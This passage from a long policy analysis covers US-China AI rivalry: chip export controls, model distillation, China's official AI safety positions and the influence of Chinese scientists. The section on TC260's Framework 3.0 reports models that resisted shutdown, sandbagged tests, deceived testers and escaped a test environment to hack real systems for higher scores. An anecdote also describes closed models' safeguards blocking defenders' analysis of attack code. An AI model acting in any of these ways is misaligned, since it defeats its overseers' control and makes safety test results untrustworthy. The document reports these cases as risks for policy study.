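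The Shenzhen meeting fits this view so far, as it produced friendly statements about AI but no published rules. McGuire's argument doesn't settle what Washington should do next. If the obstacle is China's belief that it can catch up, one remedy would be a lead so wide that Beijing gave up hope of closing it and preferred a deal. But if China expected to lose permanently, it might take greater risks to avoid that, by cutting safety tests or stealing models. McGuire thinks the talks can build some confidence, so his point is more useful as a warning against promising too much from them than as a reason to avoid them.

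### Rules as a gift to China

"We're leading China in AI," Trump said on 14 September, and he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, a Reuters report, also quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating AI's dangers. The same day, according to KPBS, he described calls for a government slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the US.

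The best argument for this view is that American rules would bind only American companies. A law that delayed their models by six months would take effect at once, and courts would enforce it. China might promise the same delay, but Washington would have no comparable way to enforce it. If AI determines which country has the stronger economy and military, the United States might never regain a lead it lost in those six months. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

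Trump's argument depends on someone being able to win the AI race and then control the technology. If a system escapes its developers' control, building it first is no advantage. The argument is also much stronger against rules that bind one country than against rules that bind both, which are what the scientists and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have in mind.

Trump's policy is less single-minded than his statements. In January he eased the ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’* described the H200 as the most advanced AI chip that Chinese customers could then have bought legally. Nvidia's newer chips stayed off limits. Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A president who believes that the winner takes everything would presumably not sell chips to his rival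 unless he agreed with Nvidia that a ban only pushes China to develop its own.

### How chip controls are meant to slow Chinese training

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, which developers run on thousands of specialised chips. Under scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power and performance, a developer with fewer or slower chips will usually end up with a weaker model. In a letter of July 2026, quoted in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei argued that because China's capacity to make chips is limited, it cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips.

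Chips are also easier to control than ideas or people because they are physical objects and the US and its allies dominate their supply chain. Chhabra (2025), who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The Commerce Department introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has repeatedly closed gaps in them since. The first rules restricted chips above a certain performance, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. A year later the department added a limit on performance density, so that Chinese companies couldn't buy more of a smaller chip instead, and extended the controls to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In December 2024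 it tightened the limits on China's own chip production. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* describes new restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including some foreign-made machines, and 140 additions to the list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, sending its data there and bringing home a trained model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 the department warned suppliers about data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, but only because of possible military or weapons uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds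 Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.

The rule of 16 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran, and from Macau.

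Suppose a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. That is about 16 million units, so the rental needs a licence. Splitting the order between two linked data centres wouldn't help, because the rule adds their capacity together. Using a middleman wouldn't help either, because indirect access counts too, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Having the data centre's owner train the model and hand it over would also need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The subsidiary could still rent 500 chips without a licence, or run a shopping site's recommendation system, which the rule exempts.

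The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government fears that buyers will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, and describes exceptions for certain American-linked companies and for approved buyers. The rule formally repeals a Biden-era worldwide licensing system, which the US had never enforced.

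The rule came into force on 19 November, and it is too early to measure its effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether operators can find out who owns their customers. WilmerHale also suggests that the department may be stretching its legal authority, since it had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access.

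The older controls have a mixed record. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap in models despite them, but remains behind in chip production. Supporters can reply that the gap would be even smaller without controls, and that Chinese developers have relied on rented chips and copied American models. When Trump offered the H200, Beijing avoided it in order to develop its own industry, so it apparently wants self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy American chips. This weakens Nvidia's argument that controls push China to make its own chips.

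### The distillation dispute

Controlling chips isn't enough to secure a lead if a rival can copy the finished models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model large numbers of questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student learns part of what the teacher can do, using a fraction of the computing power. In his July letter, Amodei said this lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would normally allow, and so partly evade the export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic made the same complaint when it urged tighter export rules that month.

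In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the US of seeking a "monopoly" of the industry, according to KPBS.

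The ministry is right that distillation is common. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a reposted Gizmodo article, says the same, and developers often use their own large models to train smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is about distillation on an industrial scale without permission. Anthropic bars access from China and, since September 2025, from majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so any Chinese developer that distils Claude is breaking Anthropic's terms. It is harder to say whether that is theft, since the developer copies the model's answers and not its trained parameters.

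Records of which accounts sent which questions could settle the factual dispute, but they belong to American companies that compete with the accused. The government advisory supports the accusation, but Beijing is unlikely to accept the word of American intelligence agencies either. The Trump administration has threatened sanctions over distillation but, as of mid-September, had not imposed them on the companies it accused.

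Supporters of an American lead rarely mention that distillation complicates their argument. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, the US can't easily pull away, because its rivals can train on the outputs of every model it releases to the public. But slower American progress would then also slow the developers who copy American models, so pacing would shrink the lead less than Trump fears. If Chinese developers depend on them only a little, chip controls matter more and stopping distillation would gain the US less time.

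### Past promises

People who want an American lead first also doubt that China would keep an agreement. They usually cite the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies afterwards, though some said the decline began before the promise. In December 2018 the US charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

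The case supports distrust, but it also supports negotiating from strength. The US had been preparing sanctions shortly before Xi made the promise, so pressure didn't prevent an agreement and may have helped to produce one. The two governments had not agreed on how to check compliance, so they could keep disputing whether China had kept the promise. A promise not to train a certain kind of model would be even harder to check from outside, because a company whose secrets are stolen can at least find traces of the theft on its own computers.

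Chhabra also questions whether Chinese companies can act independently of the state. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that the disappearance of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, from public life ended any resistance by Chinese technology companies to working with the security services. He thinks it is safe to assume that the military will use any civilian technology it finds useful. On this view, a Chinese company's promise to restrict a dangerous model means little, because the company couldn't refuse if the military asked for the model.

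Ma's case is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because he clashed with the authorities over financial regulation, not military work. The state's power over companies could also help an agreement, because if Beijing can make its developers serve the army, it can also make them stop a training run. Chhabra's point is a good reason to distrust voluntary pledges by Chinese companies, but a weaker reason to distrust a commitment the leadership wanted to keep.

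### Do controls destroy the trust an agreement needs?

Critics of this position argue that the US can't treat China as an enemy and expect it to cooperate. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser finds it unrealistic to expect China to join talks after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". The adviser also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study didn't test the leaders who make decisions.

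Some of the distrust comes from the people who would have to hold back under an agreement. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. Zhang (2026) translates his post, which spread widely in China, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu also said he had "no choice" but to join the race, even though he expected AI to take over his own work. Someone like him might welcome a slowdown by everyone, but would probably see Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown with chip controls as a way to keep China behind. China's state-run Global Times said much the same when it called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

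Amodei answers that an agreement should rest on verification, so that neither side has to trust the other. He calls the embedded evaluators the key step toward checking any promise to slow down, and wants governments to take the difficulty of checking seriously. But inspectors would need China's permission to enter its laboratories, and Beijing may suspect that Washington would use whatever they learned about its chips to tighten the next round of controls.

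This side's best evidence comes from November, when the remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead, the Chinese government called it "positive and constructive", and Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks the new controls gave Beijing more reason to stay close to Trump, because it needs him to prevent further controls. The Commerce Department said the rule was written at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the AI talks.

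China gave up little by meeting and calling for coordination, though. The Geneva talks of 2024, where the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted, ended without a date for a second round. China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict rare earths and American data centres need Chinese components. The controls therefore seem compatible with an incident channel, which China has its own reasons to want. They are a much greater obstacle to binding limits, which would require China to stop while it was behind and to let outsiders verify that it had stopped.

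The goal of a lead "as large as possible" also has no end point. If the US stated how large a lead it needed, or what China could do to have the controls relaxed, Beijing would have something to negotiate for. Amodei wants the controls to continue alongside the talks, and the Carnegie Endowment advises against trading chips for safety promises. Keeping the controls in place protects the lead, but it means American negotiators can't offer the concession China has most wanted.

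## The Chinese government's position

Chinese officials treat the American chip controls as an AI safety problem in themselves. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 lists export controls alongside faulty chips and stolen model parameters as dangers in the equipment that AI runs on. It accuses some countries of using these controls to maliciously cut the global supply chain.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use it when discussing a model that deceives its testers, a shortage of chips or a threat to Communist Party rule. An American who reads a translated promise of "AI safety" may think only of the deceptive model.

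The Chinese government holds that development and security should advance together, that AI should always remain under human control, and that the United Nations should have the central role in making global rules. It also says governments should not "overstretch" national security, by which it means citing security concerns to keep technology from other countries.

### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

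All four ideas were already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the same month as the scientists' first meeting at Ditchley Park. In the text, the Foreign Ministry called for AI to stay under human control and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also objected to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. MIRI quotes the passage in which the ministry supports discussions at the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI". The passage doesn't specify whether such an institution would inspect laboratories or just hold meetings.

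In July 2025 the ministry launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang told the conference that countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

It is unclear whether WAICO has begun work. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng Fanzhe, 2026), a People's Daily commentary of 6 August, described China as promoting WAICO's establishment. Five weeks later, TC260 listed it among the "authoritative, open" platforms that countries should make full use of, as if it already existed. Neither passage names a member state or specifies any powers for the organisation.

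Xi made his most detailed public remarks on AI at the same conference on 17 July 2026. He compared AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it had to run both fast and steadily. In the passages MIRI quotes, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated that list almost word for word in its September technical guidance.

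In the same speech, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by Mint (2026), took this as a veiled criticism of American chip controls. Beijing also presents access to AI as a right of poorer countries. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. China also plans to bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. These offers win China support at the UN, where every country has a vote in the General Assembly, and give Beijing a reason to prefer rules made there.

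### Governance should speed up

Promising both development and security becomes difficult when a safety measure would delay a product. The Qiushi website's commentator denied that there was a real conflict, writing that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. He argued that clear rules make companies more willing to invest. That is true of many rules, but the argument is harder to apply to a rule that keeps a finished model off the market.

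TC260 comes closer to ranking development and security. In one sentence, it gives them equal weight but calls innovation and development the "first priority", with preventing risks as the starting point and goal of governance. The priority isn't absolute, because TC260 also wants regulators to act promptly against dangers to human survival. But it expects AI to keep advancing while regulators watch it closely and respond.

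Zhong Yan (2026) applies the same reasoning to the break-in at Hugging Face in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article published on Qiushi's website a week after Xi's speech. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, gives Yann LeCun's objections, and then writes that a growing number of observers regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong concludes that people must never respond by refusing to develop or use AI, and should improve its governance faster. Zhong blames the incident partly on American policy, saying it leaves too much to the market, and criticises the European Union for regulating too strictly.

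On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The next day, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that all countries should therefore build a framework together, with the UN in the main role. Western advocates of binding limits agree that no country or company can solve the problem alone, but they conclude that Washington and Beijing should agree on limits.

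After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Guo also welcomed the new bilateral dialogue. According to Yeni Şafak, he described it as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. These are standard diplomatic terms, but Chinese negotiators could also use them to bring up chip controls again.

### Three versions of the Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed Chinese text on loss of control, but it is guidance that developers can ignore without breaking the law. TC260 writes it with research institutes and companies, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the Chinese government issued version 3.0 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan.

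TC260 can still influence binding rules, because it also drafts national standards, which the government can make compulsory. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry also issued a policy on AI agents, which named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said that users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final decision. These instructions suit an office assistant that deletes the wrong files, but they would be of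 little use against a system that can hide its behaviour from its developer.

The three versions of the Framework deal with that more serious danger in increasingly concrete terms.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, listed loss of control among future ethical risks. It did not rule out AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control.

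Version 2.0, published a year later, kept this scenario and added that it might begin with "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", in the translation Mint quotes. TC260 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

Version 3.0 covers behaviour that developers have already observed, including models gaining access to systems without permission, getting around safeguards, deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions. It cites models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did poorly on tests, or left a test environment and broke into real systems to raise their scores. The last case is recognisably the attack on Hugging Face, though the passage doesn't name OpenAI. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt a system and to trust safety test results.

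The change matters because a reader of the first version could dismiss the danger by denying that computers will ever become self-aware. The cases described in version 3.0 do not depend on consciousness, because trying to get a high score can be enough to make a model break the rules. Version 3.0 applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, saying that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system, and that in a serious case this could cause widespread damage without warning. Two weeks before the new version appeared, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had asked for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments.

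TC260 remains cautious about the most extreme outcome, escape from human control. It classifies this as a derivative risk, a category that also includes AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. On catastrophic risks, it wants people to "actively study" principles that countries could agree on. The scientists had already proposed five rules of their own in Beijing two and a half years earlier.

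### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning came in November, in a *Qiushi* article published four days before Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarises the article, which describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival.

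Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The outlet is important because the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials. The journal's editors have no reason to mention extinction to please a foreign audience, as a diplomat at a conference abroad might.

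More cautious readers regard the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The article doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers understand the term *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", or rapid growth in what AI can do. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually refers to AI that improves itself. With the looser translation, the article is less clearly about self-improvement, but it still includes the warning about human survival.

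*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in June in the sister journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, shows why one text can't establish the leadership's view. Yang Jianlei, one of three invited scholars who contributed, wrote that AI is a tool of production without independent consciousness or moral judgement. He described panic about machines replacing people as a kind of fog that could lead to serious strategic mistakes. In his view, China's real difficulties include its dependence on foreign training chips and its habit of following technical paths that others have opened.

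The two journals therefore published nearly opposite views within five months. The leadership may have changed its mind in between, but more likely it allows both views. Sheehan's comparison is still informative because it concerns what an authoritative journal will print, which has clearly changed. The article is also consistent with TC260's warning about self-improvement two months earlier, so it wasn't an isolated remark.

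A change of policy would have to appear elsewhere, in a speech by Xi or a rule for developers. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the article was published, but China's record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail.

### What the state security minister fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development. Chen's ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence, counter-espionage and protecting the Party's hold on power. He called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main arena of China's rivalry with the US. In Mint's account, he described threats first to Communist Party rule, then to critical infrastructure, data and the military. He thought these threats were especially serious if foreign adversaries exploited AI.

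Political security comes first in Chinese security doctrine generally, so it is unsurprising that someone in Chen's position lists it first. The order also shows how his concern differs from Andrew Yao's. Yao fears a system that nobody controls, whereas much of what Chen describes could happen with AI that works as its owner intends, if the owner is an enemy of the Party. Both would call the problem *anquan*, and both could support testing models before release, but they would test for different things.

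According to The Standard, Chen also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The scientists' London statement covered the same kind of attack but mentioned only non-state actors. Chen sees the danger in models built in the United States, the country China is supposed to cooperate with. An American promise to keep such models away from criminals would not reassure him, because he would still expect American intelligence agencies to have them.

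His article is useful evidence about the security services, an audience that scientists rarely address. The services would probably need to approve any agreement that allowed foreigners to examine Chinese models. An official who sees AI as the main arena of rivalry would ask what the foreigners might learn.

### The attack on Amodei's proposal

Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper known for its nationalism, published its editorial on Amodei the same day as Chen's article. Its editors called the plan a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes their warning that excluding China from innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

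With that last claim, the editors accept that loss of control is a danger and use it to argue against the chip controls. They don't explain in the quoted passages how exclusion would make AI harder to control. One possible reason is that developers who can't share what they learn will repeat each other's accidents. This is a fair argument for exchanging safety research, but it doesn't show that China needs the most advanced American chips, which would also help its developers build the more dangerous systems sooner.

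On 14 September, China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, criticized the plan on different grounds. Its editorial called the support of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for a slower pace a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The complaint about being invited late has some basis, because Amodei did want democratic countries to agree among themselves. But the editorial omits his plan to coordinate with China as well.

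Another Chinese response was to blame capitalism. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a commentary in Beijing Youth Daily, Yu Yongjie (2026) argued that people, not technology, cause disasters. In his view, Americans are afraid because private companies control AI and can influence the government that should restrain them. He thinks the Chinese are calmer because they expect a strong state to correct any force that threatens society.

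Yu has a point about who decides to release a dangerous model. But his argument depends on the government being able to correct a problem after noticing it, and the scientists doubt that it could do so in a loss of control. Even a strong state that can order a company to switch off its servers can't recall an open-weight model that people have already copied, or easily stop a system that has spread to computers abroad.

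None of these three articles is a statement of policy, and newspapers can be harsher than ministries. But the Foreign Ministry's criticism on 14 September was similar enough to show that the hostility to Amodei's plan was official. That hostility was directed at a slowdown designed by American companies and combined with chip controls. No American government has offered a deal in which both countries slow down equally and the controls are relaxed, so Beijing hasn't had to respond to one.

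### How the position compares with the scientists' demands

The government and the scientists agree most closely on the goal. Xi, Guo and TC260 all want AI to remain under human control, and the scientists have wanted the same since Ditchley. The two sides differ more over what governments should do to achieve it.

| The scientists' demand | The nearest official position |
|---|---|
| Human control over AI at all times | The same language, in the 2023 initiative, Xi's speech and the Framework |
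| Red lines that no system may cross | TC260 describes several of the same behaviours as risks and wants to study shared principles on catastrophic risk |
| Independent audits and safety tests before release | Developer obligations, security assessments, state-backed standards and outside testing |
| A legal compact on testing and delayed release | A mandatory Chinese standard for AI agents, still being drafted; no compact with other countries |
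| An international body to coordinate standards and verification | A UN-led framework and WAICO, with no stated powers of inspection |
| Special responsibility for the US and China | Support for the bilateral dialogue, with the UN at the centre |
| Joint defence against attacks by non-state actors | Talks with Washington, alongside Chen's warning about American models |
| Special caution over open-weight releases | TC260 accepts the main risks, while People's Daily has praised open models as a safeguard |
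| A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No official support |

The disagreement over audits is mainly about who does the checking. Reuters noted that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic wants to do. China's existing assessments might make compulsory safety tests easier to introduce there than in the US, but the tests would be less useful to foreigners if the results went only to the state.

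Views on open-weight models differ within the official system. TC260 writes that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards in such models, and that developers can't repair every copy. The scientists made nearly the same points in London. But TC260 also criticises closed models, because their developers alone design the safeguards and outsiders find the rules hard to check. Meng favoured openness more strongly in his People's Daily commentary. He recalled that Hugging Face's engineers had to investigate the July attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards in several closed models kept them from analysing the attack code. He concluded that risks are harder to hide when more people can see the code. His example shows that open models can help defenders, but the same features would also help an attacker.

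The closest the official press has come to supporting a slowdown is an interview with Zeng Yi, which People's Daily published on 9 January as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) and China Daily ran in English in February. Zeng said that building the first superintelligence might not need international cooperation but making it safe would, and he wanted an efficient international body with the power to act. According to People's Daily, he would rather slow down slightly and make safety solid than rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, printed this case for slowing down as a scientist's opinion, and China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

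No minister or regulator has publicly adopted Zeng's proposal, and the government's behaviour suggests it prefers a different approach. Mint reported that when Anthropic released Mythos earlier in 2026, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it.

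## How much the scientists influence Beijing

Chinese officials and the scientists share the goal of human control, but a professor's signature does not necessarily show what Beijing will accept. People interpret the signatures in three ways. Yao, Xue and their colleagues may be shaping policy, they may be voicing what the state already permits or wants foreigners to hear, or they may be speaking for themselves, with little effect on anyone in power.

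Much of the evidence is consistent with the scientists shaping policy, voicing the state's views, or having little effect. A state university might publicise a warning because professors had persuaded the leadership, because the leadership found the warning useful, or because nobody important minded. Officials' actions would be better evidence. If the scientists shape policy, officials would probably take up demands that originated with them, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, even when this put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. If the scientists voice the state's views, officials would usually make a point before the scientists did, and it would feature more at foreign conferences than in instructions to Chinese ministries. If the scientists have little effect, officials would probably respond to accidents and foreign research, and would not adopt the demands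 that disadvantage Chinese developers.

### Advice to the leadership

The best argument that Chinese scientists influence Beijing is that they have a role in government that American scientists mostly lack. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that senior academics often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less willing or able to shape public debate. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that policy doesn't all come from Xi and that intellectuals help frame it.

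Xue is the best example of a scientist who may have influenced Beijing. In 2021, the expert committee he chaired called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words two years later. Sheehan cautions that the 2021 text was soft law from a single ministry and may not have reflected the leadership's views. If Xue did influence the later wording, he did so as a government adviser, before he had signed any IDAIS statement.

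Xue also has regular access to officials. In March 2024, two weeks after the scientists drew up their red lines in Beijing, he spoke as dean of Schwarzman College at the China Development Forum, which the State Council's research centre hosts. Zhang Ya-Qin was on the same panel. Xue said that companies don't know what the government worries about most, and the government doesn't know what risks the technology might bring, so the two sometimes share a "common ignorance". In March 2026 the dean of Schwarzman College was back at the forum, beside Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, who said people must never let AI become able to escape their control. But the 2024 panel also included the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC and the head of a mining company, so the forum is partly a place for Beijing to talk to foreign business.

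Two scientists who have briefed the Politburo on AI are not on the signatory lists for the first four IDAIS meetings. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen of Peking University and his co-authors expected a self-improving AI to cause catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures, but at the 2024 World AI Conference he described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's conference. He had not spoken publicly on the subject before, so it is unclear whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

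The official summary of the April session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, a list Xi repeated in July 2026. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists' group may be influencing the leadership. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the meeting emphasised the session's attention to AI adoption and applications. The leadership probably heard both messages, and it has acted faster on adoption.

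### Officials at the IDAIS meetings

The IDAIS scientists have presented their proposals to Chinese officials at least twice. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on the red lines on the first day and showed them to senior officials and chief executives on the second. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists presented their statement on deception to senior officials and technology executives, but IDAIS doesn't report how the officials responded.

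The organisers don't give the officials' names, ministries or ranks, so "senior" could describe someone who drafts AI rules or someone with no responsibility for them. The officials could also show enthusiasm without committing to anything, since nobody had asked them to sign. The order of events is more useful evidence. If the scientists finished the text before the officials saw it, the state probably didn't write it as a message for foreigners, though the Chinese participants may have cleared sensitive points beforehand.

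Other meetings around the Shanghai session are better documented. Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also told Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI, whose founder signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably discussed dangers such as loss of control, but the official summaries don't specify any. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", a standard official phrase. The scientists can therefore reach senior officials, but there is no record of what those officials did afterwards.

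The strongest claim for the dialogues' influence comes from Zhang Ya-Qin. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of the 2024 Venice meeting, he says many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS results as a credible reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang helped found the series and doesn't name a specific policy, so his claim needs checking against what China had done by then.

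The scientists had published only two statements before Venice. The most important Chinese text to follow them was the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for an AI safety oversight system. Sheehan notes that the Party grouped AI risks with threats to public safety such as contaminated food and biological hazards, rather than with its concerns about online content. An expert interviewed by China Media Project also thought official use of "AI safety" was moving closer to the Western meaning. But the Party didn't adopt the scientists' red lines, their registration scheme or their target for research spending. Officials may well have read the statements while drafting policy, as Zhang suggests, but there is no public evidence that they changed a rule because of them.

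### CnAISDA

The scientists' clearest success is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the US had announced in November 2023. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. Rival groups then competed to become China's counterpart, and new institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai.

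The government had its own reason to want an AI safety institute. In November 2024 an international network of such institutes met for the first time in San Francisco, and China was not among its ten members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no institute to send, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

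CnAISDA was founded in February 2025, though its name appeared months earlier. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Internet Archive first captured a website with the same Chinese name that month, but the site named no people or institutions. DigiChina reports that experts in Beijing were still saying in late October and early November that China had not announced its institute. CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, and Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) also gives February 2025 as the founding date.

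CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

CCID is an odd member of the network because it has done little work on AI risk and mainly serves industry, including semiconductor firms. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support or represent development alongside the members that work on safety. The network structure meant the government did not have to choose one of the rival groups.

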